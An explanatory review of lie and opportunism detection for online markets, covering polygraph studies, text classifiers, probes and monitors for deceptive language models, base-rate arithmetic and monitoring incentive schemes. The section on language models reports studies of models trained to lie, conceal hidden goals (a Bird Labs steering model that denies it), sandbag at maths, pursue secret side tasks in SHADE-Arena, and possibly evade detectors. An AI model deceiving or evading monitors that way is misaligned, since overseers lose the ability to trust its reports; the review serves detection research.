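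The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) based its estimates on 57 studies, most of them weak. It concluded that tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least for people not trained to beat them. The median accuracy index across 52 laboratory datasets was 0.86. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen truth-teller, not the percentage of verdicts that were right. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

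The Council thought that accuracy in practice was almost certainly lower. Laboratory tests are more uniform than real ones, and in field studies the test can influence the evidence used to check it. If a guilty suspect fails a polygraph, the police may question them harder and get a confession, which is then recorded as a success for the polygraph. If the guilty suspect passes, the police may let them go, and nobody discovers the mistake.

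A later review, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), was more favourable. It covered 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. On average, 88% of liars and 84% of truth-tellers were correctly identified, although the reviewers warn that these averages mix studies with different scoring rules. In 11 typical studies, 86% of verdicts were right, excluding inconclusive results, which made up 10% of results for guilty people and 18% for innocent people. One reviewer works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

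Honts and colleagues also found that verdicts agreed with the truth more closely in field studies (a correlation of 0.76) than in experiments (0.64), and they take this as evidence that laboratory results apply to real cases. But the confession problem would produce the same pattern. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) argues that research quality had changed little since 2003 and that the test's error rate is still unknown. The evidence clearly shows that the polygraph detects something, but it doesn't justify relying on the figure of 86% outside the laboratory.

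Almost all the evidence also concerns specific incidents, where a question such as "Did you know this cup was cracked when you sold it?" has a definite answer. General screening uses broader questions, such as "Have you ever deceived a customer?", and honest people may disagree about what counts. The Council expected such screening to be less accurate.

The concealed information test is less common but fits the definition of opportunism more closely, because it looks for hidden knowledge and does not depend on a lie. The examiner presents several plausible details, only one of which is correct. For example, the examiner might ask a seller whether the cup has a chipped rim, a loose handle, a cracked bottom or a faded pattern. A seller who has never inspected the cup should react similarly to all four, while one who has seen the crack should react more strongly when it is mentioned.

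*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes a meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. The average difference between people with and without the concealed knowledge was 1.55 standard deviations, and 2.1 in mock crimes. These are large effects, but there is little evidence from real cases. Honts and colleagues, who favour the rival test, say that the test's accuracy in the field has never been established and that existing field data show it misses many guilty people. Only Japan uses it widely, and even there it is used in well under 1% of criminal investigations.

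### Detecting lies in writing

An online market can check its sellers' listings, messages and reviews for deception, since it has no sensors on the sellers themselves. To build a text detector, researchers label statements as honest or deceptive, convert the text into numbers such as word counts, and train a classifier to predict the labels.

In a 2026 review of 25 years of this work, Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined results for 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for an equal mix of lies and truths. That is well above unaided human judgement, but about the same as the 70 or 71% reached by older methods in which trained people score a statement by hand. The reviewers suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75%. Language models fine-tuned for the task did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical classifiers, while large language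 models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the much stronger models released since.

The labels are often doubtful. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object in front of the speaker. More often, researchers told some participants to lie and trusted that they did.

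Identifying fake reviews is the most common task in research on detecting deception, featuring in 42% of the reports. Many used the same collections of reviews, in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A classifier can score well on these by learning to distinguish travellers' writing from crowdworkers', without learning anything about deception. It might then be useless against fake reviews by a hotel owner who has stayed in the hotel. Fake reviews and stories about past experiences, the next most common task, also have little in common with a seller's answers to a buyer's questions in a chat.

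A detector's performance in a new setting is therefore more informative than its original score. According to the 2026 review, testing on a different dataset reduces accuracy by up to 4.7 points on average. This figure may understate the problem, because only 24% of classifiers were tested this way and some of the new datasets may have resembled the old ones.

Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained a language model called FLAN-T5 on 2,500 opinions, 5,506 accounts of memories and 1,640 statements of intention. About half of each set was deceptive. When they trained and tested the model on the same kind of statement, it was right 80.6% of the time for opinions, 76.9% for memories and 71.5% for intentions. When they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, it did no better than chance. This may be because concrete words were a sign of truthfulness in the statements of intention but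 of deception in the opinions, so what the model learned about them from one would be wrong for the other.

Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the success in this field comes from such quirks. They asked people to argue in writing for a given statement, and used the participants' reported beliefs to decide which arguments were deceptive. In later versions, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing, in case writing the argument had changed their minds. Detectors that did well on other datasets performed at nearly chance level on these arguments, and the usual verbal cues were almost unrelated to deception. This may be an unusually hard case, because little was at stake for the participants and many people can argue well for something they don't believe. Deception might be easier to detect when a seller has to invent details about a cup.

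Another weakness of general-purpose chatbots is that their bias depends on how they are used. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models classified most arguments as truthful, but became more likely to classify them as deceptive when asked to reason step by step. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports a Michigan State University study in which AI recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it judged about four in five honest people to be lying. In settings that did not resemble an interrogation, it leaned towards believing people, as humans do.

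### Three ways to test a language model

When the seller is itself a language model, there is more to examine than its messages. The simplest approach is to question it. After a suspicious answer, an examiner asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares how probable the model considers each reply:

score = log *p*(admits lying) − log *p*(denies lying)

When asked whether it lied, a model may deny it and still assign an unusually high probability to admitting it. Questions unrelated to the suspected lie can also be used. In a method tested at the UK AI Security Institute (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, *Did you lie?*), the examiner asks 50 such yes-or-no questions, and a classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that tends to follow a lie.

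In another approach, a second model judges the transcript. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge that can read this reasoning may find an explicit plan to deceive. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that a model was lying, and counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. Coffey and colleagues also used this type of monitor in their car sales.

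The remaining approach looks inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest version, if *h* is the list of activations, the probe calculates

*P*(lie) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights to examples of honest and dishonest statements. Larger probes combine activations from several layers and many words.

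Questioning and probing can also be combined. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the transcript and write in the model's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions. Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of anything in the conversation that changes both scores equally. Because the question can follow any action, the method can also be used on agents that misbehave without mentioning it.

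### Establishing that a model lied

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples in which a model definitely lied. A false answer isn't enough, because the model may be mistaken. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation clearly contains the fact, for example because a tool has just returned an inspection report that mentions the crack.
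- The model states the fact when it has no incentive to say otherwise, but contradicts it under pressure.
- The model could not have done well in its training without absorbing the fact.

Their training data consists of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half honest and half not, and nearly all of it relies on the conversation itself or on well-known facts. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. For one test, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a falsehood.

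Lying is harder to verify in models trained to lie. Researchers may, for instance, train a model to hold a secret and deny it, but the model may learn only to recite the denial and have no secret to hide. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be lying about. This undermines both the good and the bad results of earlier studies.

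They therefore trained 13 new models and kept only the lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. For example, one model supposedly believed its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. It had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models used the expected gender in 60% of such tests for one base model and 78% for a newer one. The tests did not force the models to reveal the belief, so these rates would not necessarily reach 100%.

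### How accurate the detectors are

The results depend heavily on whether the lies came from instructions or from training. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. When a model was instructed to lie about trivia, the unrelated questions and two kinds of probe typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. Across 31 models, detection was generally better on more capable ones. When the lies came from training, the scores fell to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, 0.52 for an existing type of probe and 0.65 for a new one trained on answers to "Did you lie?"

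The judge model scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an unfair advantage because it could read the models' written reasoning, and the researchers had selected lies whose motive was visible there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful alongside other tools. They also found an error in how an influential earlier study had set its threshold. That study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the share caught fell to 73.2% after correction.

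Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data and larger probes. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, their best probe scored 0.987 on the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, and the best text monitor scored 0.977. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps taken by the agent Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor running on the model Kimi K3 did. But the text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, and some commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

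The probes also did well where a transcript alone cannot show whether a model is being deceptive. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive topics. Every type of probe scored at least 0.98 at separating these statements from truthful answers on all but the smallest model tested.

In the test closest to opportunism, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials with 2% false alarms. With customers on the free tier, the same model behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had such a goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free-tier customers. If so, checking an agent under one set of conditions may not reveal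 how it will behave with a different customer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on seven models with hidden goals that Cooney and colleagues had trained. It did well on most of them, but scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and only 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. Asking the model a question and comparing the probabilities of its replies worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 over all eight models, so a simple question may be enough to detect this kind of secret.

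It is unclear whether one detector can cover every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the accuracy index by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which threat they face and use a probe designed for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results partly answer this concern, since training on one varied dataset carried over to several quite different tests, but that dataset contains only falsehoods. *AgentDecept* (2026) treats falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate targets for probes. A market would need a probe for concealment to detect sellers who withhold information.

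These benchmark scores may also be hard to reproduce in practice. In the agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same data they used to measure performance, whereas a market operator has to choose one in advance. They also found that vague questions caused false alarms in long tasks, and they say false alarms could be an obstacle to real use. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each step an agent takes, so if errors at different steps were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Both people and language models can learn to evade some detectors, so accuracy against a determined cheat may be lower than any of these figures.

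### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when opportunism is rare. Suppose 200 of a market's 10,000 exchanges (2%) are opportunistic, and its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 180 opportunistic exchanges and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only about 27% of its 670 flags are correct.

In general, if *r* is the share of exchanges that are opportunistic, *c* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

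*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When *r* is small, the false alarm rate matters most. For 95% of flags to be correct in this market, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, fifty times lower than its current rate. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. This detector classifies about 95% of exchanges correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 98% correctly.

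The same calculation gives a rough comparison of the methods above. The figures for a text classifier come from *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, which describes a language model trained on 1,536 statements. The model detected 81% of lies, and its other reported scores imply that it also flagged 47% of truthful speakers as lying.

| | Lies caught | False alarms | Flags per 10,000 exchanges | Correct flags |
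|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 47% | 39% | 3,920 | 2% |
| Text classifier | 81% | 47% | 4,770 | 3% |
| Polygraph, on favourable figures | 88% | 16% | 1,710 | 10% |
| The detector in the example | 90% | 5% | 670 | 27% |
| Probe on the Bird Labs model | 94% | 2% | 380 | 49% |

Each row assumes the detector would do as well in this market as in its own test, which is generous. An accusation from an unaided person would be almost useless as evidence, since only 2% of exchanges are opportunistic to begin with.

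The table also assumes that every opportunistic seller lies and that no other seller does. Suppose instead that half of the opportunistic sellers stay silent. The detector still catches 90% of lies, but it flags the silent sellers at the same 5% rate as honest ones. It now catches 95 of the 200 opportunistic sellers, and the share of flags that correctly identify opportunism falls from 27% to 16%. If one in ten of the other exchanges also contains a harmless lie, such as a bluff about the lowest acceptable price, the detector flags 90% of those too. The share then falls to about 7%, even though the detector is as good at detecting lies as before.

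The National Research Council gives a more extreme example, in which 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies. A polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports, set to catch 8 of the spies, would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A higher threshold for failing the test would reduce this number to 39 but would miss 8 of the 10 spies. The Council advised that if agencies used such screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee.

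The same advice applies to the market. When 73% of flags are wrong, a flag justifies a request that an honest seller can easily meet, such as one for a photograph of the underside of the cup, but not a fine, a suspension or a public warning. The monitor's main benefit is that the market can inspect 670 exchanges instead of 10,000 and still find 180 of the 200 opportunistic ones.

A follow-up check can make the evidence much stronger if its errors are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose the check also catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. Of the 670 flagged exchanges, it would confirm 162 real cases and about 25 false ones, so 87% of the confirmed cases would be real. A similar detector run on the same messages would help much less, because it might also flag an honest seller with an odd writing style. Filling the cup with water is a better check because it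 doesn't depend on anything the seller wrote. The water shows whether the cup is cracked, while the detector provides evidence about whether the seller knew.

The market could also use the detector only after a buyer has complained about a crack. If 30% of such complaints involved opportunism, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. About one flag in nine would still fall on a seller who had made an honest mistake.

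## Where to monitor, at what cost and who does it

A detector's flags are more often correct where opportunism is more common, so it helps to know in advance which exchanges in a market to watch. Luo and colleagues call an agent's potential to act opportunistically its opportunistic propensity. This requires ability, meaning that the agent knows enough to exploit another agent, and desire, meaning that no other action open to it is clearly better.

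### Which actions an agent would consider

An agent can choose only among actions that it knows it can perform. Somebody holding a phone cannot call a friend without knowing the number, even though dialling it is physically possible. If Ac(*s*) is the set of physically possible actions in state *s*, then the subjectively available actions of agent *i* are those that are possible in every state the agent cannot rule out:

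Ac(*i*, *s*) = ⋂ Ac(*s*′), over all *s*′ in *K*(*i*, *s*)

Doing nothing is always possible, so this set is never empty.

The agent then discards any action that another available action dominates. Action *a*′ dominates *a* when, given what the agent knows, every possible outcome of *a*′ is better than every possible outcome of *a*. The agent compares outcomes using its ranked values. The remaining actions are its rational alternatives.

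The seller in the earlier example ranks the full price above honesty, and honesty above a clear shelf. Selling the cracked cup and hiding the crack dominates both keeping it and throwing it away, so it is this seller's only rational alternative. If a collector would pay full price for the cup despite knowing about the crack, an open sale to the collector satisfies all three values and dominates the hidden sale. But if, as far as the seller knows, such a collector may not exist, the open sale is not subjectively available. The hidden sale is then still the best option the seller knows of, and the seller cheats the buyer partly out of ignorance.

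Dominance is a demanding test. Suppose a seller doesn't know whether the day will be busy or quiet. Buyers pay extra for a guarantee, so an honest sale brings in $20 on a busy day and $10 on a quiet one, while a dishonest sale brings in $15 or $5. The honest sale earns more on either kind of day, but the test doesn't eliminate the dishonest sale, because $15 on a busy day is better than $10 on a quiet one. Luo considers comparing actions state by state, which would eliminate the dishonest sale, but prefers the other test because of its connection to dominated strategies in game theory, although game theorists normally use the state-by-state comparison. Because of this choice, the framework predicts opportunism in some cases where a sensible seller would be honest.

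The framework also covers only one decision at a time. Its sellers never give up a profitable chance to cheat to protect their reputation, so it again gives too many warnings. But it can also miss a longer plan, such as selling ten undamaged cups at a loss to collect good reviews before selling a cracked one.

### Predicting opportunism

Let φ be the statement that action *a* would promote the most important value that changes for agent *i* and demote the most important value that changes for agent *j*. According to the theorem, opportunism by *i* towards *j* is likely in state *s* exactly when three conditions hold:

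1. *i* knows φ and *j* does not.
2. The action leaves *i* better off and *j* worse off.
3. No action in Ac(*i*, *s*) dominates *a*.

The second condition adds nothing, since an agent in this model can know φ only if φ is true.

A more serious problem is that the list leaves out one requirement in the definition of opportunism, that *i* knows that *j* does not know φ. The short 2017 statement of the theorem includes this requirement, because its first condition is "knowledge asymmetry". Luo omits it when spelling out the condition in terms of the states that each agent considers possible, and later versions of the theorem omit it too. The proof then uses the shorter condition as if it were the whole definition.

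So the listed conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the buyer has not noticed a crack that the seller knows about, but the seller thinks the buyer may have noticed it. All three conditions can hold, yet the sale is not opportunistic by the definition. The error makes the theorem overcautious, which is better than missing opportunism when someone is deciding where to put monitors. It is easy to fix by adding the condition that, in every state *i* considers possible, *j* does not know φ.

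To apply the theorem to a whole system, Luo gives an algorithm that runs in O(*nmk*²) time, where *n* is the number of transitions in the system, *m* is the largest number of actions available to an agent in any state, and *k* is the largest number of states that an agent cannot tell apart. For each transition, the algorithm compares the action with up to *m* alternatives, pairing up to *k* possible outcomes of one action with up to *k* of the other. With 1,000 transitions, 10 actions and 20 indistinguishable states, it checks at most 4 million pairs, which is trivial for a computer. Adding the missing clause would take at most about *k*² more steps per transition and not change the bound.

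The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. A stall with 30 cups, each either cracked or sound, has more than a billion possible states. A buyer who cannot see any cracks cannot tell these states apart, so *k* is over a billion too. In practice, a designer would have to model one cup at a time and assume that the others don't matter.

The bound also assumes that the agents' values are known. A designer who doesn't know them would have to repeat the check for every plausible combination, and the more combinations are included, the more of the market looks dangerous. The algorithm stops at the first instance of likely opportunism it finds, so it shows only whether the system contains any. To learn where to put monitors, the designer should let it run to the end and list every instance, which takes no longer in the worst case.

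### Where no monitor is needed

It is sometimes easier to show that opportunism cannot happen. If two agents have exactly the same knowledge, neither can be opportunistic towards the other:

*K*(*i*, *s*) = *K*(*j*, *s*) implies ¬Opportunism(*i*, *j*, *a*)

The proof is that if the same states are possible for both agents, each knows whatever the other knows, so the first condition fails. Luo concludes that a designer does not need to monitor for opportunism in such a context. Monitoring is also unnecessary where the agents have the same values, or values that do not clash over the action.

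A seller cannot exploit a buyer who knows as much as the seller or more. But a buyer who knows more may be able to exploit the seller. At a flea market, for example, a buyer who recognises a dirty cup as a valuable antique can exploit a seller who does not.

Ruling out exchanges like this would make a detector much more useful. Take the earlier example of a market with 10,000 exchanges, where only about 27% of the detector's flags were correct. Suppose an inspector has examined the goods in 8,000 of the exchanges and given the same full report to both sides, so that all 200 opportunistic exchanges are among the other 2,000. If the market runs the detector only on those 2,000, it gets 180 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 67% are correct. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but it no longer produces false flags on the 8,000 inspected exchanges.

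However, the result covers only ignorance of an action's effects. A buyer who has paid in advance knows that if the seller kept the money and sent nothing, the seller would gain and the buyer would lose. So this fraud is not opportunistic under the formula, even though the buyer doesn't expect it. A modeller can include it by treating the seller's plan as one of the facts that the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. But then the two would have equal knowledge only if they knew each other's plans, which no market can arrange. So a market that provides inspection reports doesn't need to monitor for hidden cracks in cups, but it still has to check that the cups arrive.

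### The cost and order of checks

When a market does need a monitor, the cost depends on what the monitor checks and how. Luo treats monitoring as checking a list of facts, some before the action and some after it, and assigns a cost to each fact. The monitor reports opportunism only if every fact on the list holds.

If one fact implies another, Luo's monitor checks only the first. For example, "the seller has received the full price" implies "the seller has received a payment", so confirming the first is enough. Luo assumes that working out such implications costs nothing because a computer can do it, whereas checking facts may require cameras.

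The monitor can also stop as soon as one fact turns out to be false, so the order of the checks affects the expected cost. Suppose two independent checks cost 1 and 4, and each is equally likely to pass or fail. If the lower-cost check goes first, the expected cost is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, because the second check is needed only half the time. If the higher-cost check goes first, the expected cost is 4 + ½ × 1 = 4.5. Luo proves that going from lowest to highest cost is best for a list of any length, provided that each check passes with probability ½. The saving is an average over many cases. In a single case, only the last fact may be false, and the monitor then has to run every check.

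Real checks rarely pass exactly half the time, so the rule of running the cheapest check first can be wrong. Suppose it costs 1 to confirm that the seller has the money, which is true of 99% of completed sales. It costs 2 to examine a photograph of the cup's underside, which shows a crack in 10% of cases. Assume the two are independent and the second check is run only if the first passes. Checking payment first then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, because the photograph must still be examined in 99% of cases. Examining the photograph first has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1.

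The general rule for independent checks is to divide each check's cost by its probability of failing and start with the lowest result. In the example, this gives 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 for the payment and 2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2.2 for the photograph. When all the checks are equally likely to pass, the rule reduces to Luo's.

Skipping implied facts can also be a mistake when the monitor can stop early, because a low-cost redundant check may eliminate cases before a higher-cost check is needed. Suppose confirming that the full price was paid costs 4, while confirming that there was any payment at all costs 1 and fails half the time. Paying the full price implies a payment, so Luo's monitor would check only the price, at a cost of 4. Checking for a payment first, and for the full price only if there was one, costs 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 on average.

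Luo sorts all the facts into a single sequence by cost, including those from before the action and those from after it. But the monitor cannot wait to see whether the money arrives and then go back to check whether the cup was cracked before the sale, unless the market has kept a record of the earlier state, such as a dated photograph. Making that record adds a cost to every sale.

Luo's costs also cover only the checks, not the harm from missing a fraud or accusing an honest seller. They can therefore help a market's operators find the cheapest way to run a monitor, but not decide whether to run one.

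### Paying agents to watch each other

Monitoring a large market may be too expensive, and fines may not cover the cost if traders can leave and return under another name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the agents monitor each other in return for tokens. Agents need the tokens to use the system, but the tokens have no value outside it.

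Their example is a website with rules about what agents may post, such as a ban on copyrighted images. An agent pays one token to post. Before the post appears, the system calls for volunteers and picks one at random to check it. If the post breaks a rule, the system discards it and the volunteer earns tokens. Otherwise, the volunteer earns nothing.

The first case is agents that break the rules only by accident, with probability *b* per post. The reward for catching a violation is 1/*b* tokens, so a check earns *b* × 1/*b* = 1 token on average, which is the price of a post. For example, if one post in five is bad, each catch earns five tokens.

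Alechina and colleagues have the agents pay these rewards themselves, which keeps the total number of tokens constant. An agent that posts pays its token to another agent chosen at random, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. If a central bank paid the rewards instead, a lucky run of catches would put so many tokens into the system that hardly any agent would need to volunteer, and an unlucky run would leave so few that hardly any could post.

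Each agent follows a threshold strategy, volunteering whenever it has fewer than *k* tokens. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in Luo's algorithm.) The main theorem is that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, there is a threshold *k* at which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. In a large system, the share of agents with any given number of tokens stabilizes. An agent can therefore predict how many others will volunteer, and so how low it can safely let its own supply fall. In this equilibrium, volunteers check every post and catch every violation.

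A threshold of zero is also an equilibrium, but a bad one, in which nobody volunteers and everybody posts unchecked. No agent has a reason to leave this equilibrium either, so the operator should announce the good one and ask agents to follow it. The operator must also choose the number of tokens carefully. More tokens per agent make it less likely that somebody who wants to post lacks the tokens to do so, but if the average number per agent reaches the threshold, nobody volunteers and monitoring stops.

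The scheme cannot work perfectly against opportunists, who break rules on purpose. If volunteers caught every violation, nobody would gain by attempting one, so there would be nothing to catch. Volunteers would then earn nothing and stop looking, and opportunists could gain from violations again.

The solution is to check only some posts. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent and an undetected bad one is worth κ, which is greater than 1. If the system checks a share 1 − 1/κ of posts, a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. When κ = 4, this means checking 75% of posts. The operator then picks a small target rate of violations β\* and sets the reward at 1/β\* tokens. If the observed rate is β, the system checks a share

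1 − β\*/(βκ)

With κ = 4 and a target violation rate of 1%, the system checks 50% of posts when the violation rate is 0.5%, 75% when it is 1% and 87.5% when it is 2%. Agents have an incentive to break the rules more often when checks are rare and less often when they are frequent, which pushes the violation rate back to the target.

The operator can set the target violation rate as low as it likes, but not at zero, because the scheme needs a few violations to pay its monitors. Alechina and colleagues call this reliance on continued violations perverse. A market might avoid it by planting fake violations for volunteers to find. A low target also doesn't reduce the work. Volunteers still check 75% of posts, and with a target of 1% they receive a reward of 100 tokens about once in 100 checks, so an agent that isn't very patient may well give up before receiving one.

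The scheme moves the burden of monitoring from the operator to the agents. If a fraction *b* of posts are bad, each violation does harm *C* to the system, and each check places a burden α on the volunteer, then monitoring accidental violations is worthwhile overall when *C* > (*b* + α)/*b*. If α is 0.1, a tenth of the value of a post, the harm from a violation must exceed 1.5 times the value of a post when one post in five is bad, and 11 times that value when one in a hundred is.

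Alechina and colleagues also simulated the accidental case, with a threshold of five tokens, an average of two tokens per agent and one bad post in five. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the predicted one over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far, which they think may still be tolerable. Even from the most unequal starting point, the distribution took only about five rounds per agent to get close to the predicted one. These simulations are good evidence that tokens keep circulating in systems of a realistic size, but they don't show that self-interested agents would choose the threshold strategy, because the simulated agents were made to follow it.

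The scheme has some protection against cheating by the monitors. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent cannot escape its share of the work by leaving and rejoining. The system picks both the monitor and the payer at random, so if two agents agree to post violations for each other to catch, each is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. The scheme is more vulnerable to saboteurs, because the agents keep the accounts jointly and stop the system if they disagree. In the basic version, a single agent can therefore stop the system by lying about who has how many tokens.

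For detecting opportunism in a market, the most restrictive assumption is that anyone who checks a violation will recognise it and can prove it. This holds for a stolen photograph or a listing without the required picture of the cup's underside, but not for a crack that only the seller has seen, which a volunteer can't find on a web page however many tokens are offered. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues address a different problem, that people on sites such as Wikipedia may legitimately disagree about what counts as a violation. They combine tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a report according to how it relates to other people's reports. A misleading description of a cup might need this approach, since honest monitors could disagree about whether it is misleading.

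### How closely to watch when the risk changes

The analysis so far assumes that the risk is fixed. In a real market it rises and falls, for example when a new trick spreads among sellers and then stops working. Monitoring is the main way to detect such changes, so if a market stops monitoring a group of sellers because they look honest, later changes in their behavior may go undetected.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyses this problem. It begins with an example from New York City, where inspectors look for homes that landlords have illegally divided into smaller units. Inspectors used to follow up the most serious-sounding complaints, and 13% of their visits ended in an order to vacate. When the city began to predict violations from its data, the figure rose above 70%. That figure covers only the buildings that inspectors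 visited, so it gives no information about the ones they stopped visiting.

In the model, the risk is either high or low and switches between the two at random. Sellers get opportunities to cheat only when it is high. The market chooses a monitoring intensity *y* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of catching any given violation. If it catches one, it knows that the risk is high. If it finds nothing, its estimate *p* that the risk is high changes at the rate

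d*p*/d*t* = ρ_L(1 − *p*) − ρ_H *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)λ*xy*

Here ρ_L is the rate at which low risk turns into high risk, ρ_H is the rate of the reverse change, λ is the rate of opportunities when the risk is high, and *x* is the share of those opportunities that sellers take. The first two terms move the estimate towards its long-run average. The last term adjusts the estimate when the market looks and finds nothing, and it is zero when *y* = 0.

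Che and colleagues compare three policies. A static policy always uses the long-run average risk. A short-sighted policy updates its risk estimate from the data but monitors only when the expected immediate harm exceeds the cost of monitoring. The optimal policy also accounts for the information that monitoring provides for later decisions. Surprisingly, the short-sighted policy does no better in the long run than the static one, even though it uses the data.

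For example, suppose each level of risk lasts a month on average, sellers cheat four times a month when the risk is high, each undetected violation costs 1, and full monitoring costs 1.5 a month. The risk is high half the time, so the expected harm without monitoring is 2 a month. The static policy therefore monitors fully all the time and loses 1.5 a month. The short-sighted policy monitors fully until the estimated probability of high risk drops to 0.375, where the expected harm, 4 × 0.375, equals the cost of 1.5. It then cuts monitoring to about 27%, which is just enough to hold the estimate there until the next detection. Monitoring now costs 0.4 a month and the undetected violations cost 1.1, so the total is still 1.5. The total could fall only if the estimate dropped further, but that would require monitoring that the policy rules out because it costs more than the harm it immediately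 prevents.

The optimal policy continues full monitoring below that point, because the information gained will be useful later. If the goal is to minimize the market's long-run average loss, the best cutoff in this example is about 0.29, where monitoring falls only to about half. The loss is then about 1.42 a month, 6% less than under the other two policies. When violations are very rare or very common, the optimal policy has no advantage, because all three policies end up never monitoring or always monitoring.

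The equivalence between the first two policies depends on the market learning about violations only from its own monitoring. If buyers sometimes complain about violations that the monitor missed, the absence of complaints is also evidence. The estimate can then fall below the short-sighted cutoff without any monitoring, and the data may become valuable. This is encouraging for marketplaces, which receive many complaints, at least about defects that buyers eventually discover.

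The model also assumes that a detection is never wrong. A market using one of the lie detectors described earlier would often get false alarms. If it treated each one as proof of high risk, it would keep returning to full monitoring of honest sellers.

Sellers may also respond to monitoring. Che and colleagues suppose that a seller cheats only when the chance of getting caught is below some threshold. A market that could commit to monitoring slightly above this threshold would deter everyone. But once nobody cheats, monitoring seems a waste of money, so the market has a reason to stop. Under the static policy in the example, sellers take 75% of their opportunities to cheat, which is just enough to make monitoring worth its cost. Under the optimal policy, the market monitors more than the immediate harm would justify, because monitoring also provides information. When opportunities are frequent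 enough, this extra monitoring reduces cheating and so partly substitutes for a commitment.

This advantage disappears if sellers can see the market's detection record, because they can work out its current estimate and adjust their cheating so that the market gains nothing by looking further. All three policies then lead to the same loss. A market therefore has some reason to keep its recent detections secret.

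Most markets have many groups of sellers to watch and a limited budget. The groups' risk estimates are not directly comparable, since a 60% chance of a high risk that lasts for years may call for a different response from a 60% chance of one that ends within days. Che and colleagues suggest giving each group a Whittle index, a standard tool for such problems. A group's index is the highest monitoring cost at which watching that group on its own would still be worthwhile, counting the value of the information gained. The market watches the group with the highest index and divides its effort when there is a tie. This rule is not always optimal, but under certain conditions it is close to optimal when there are many groups.

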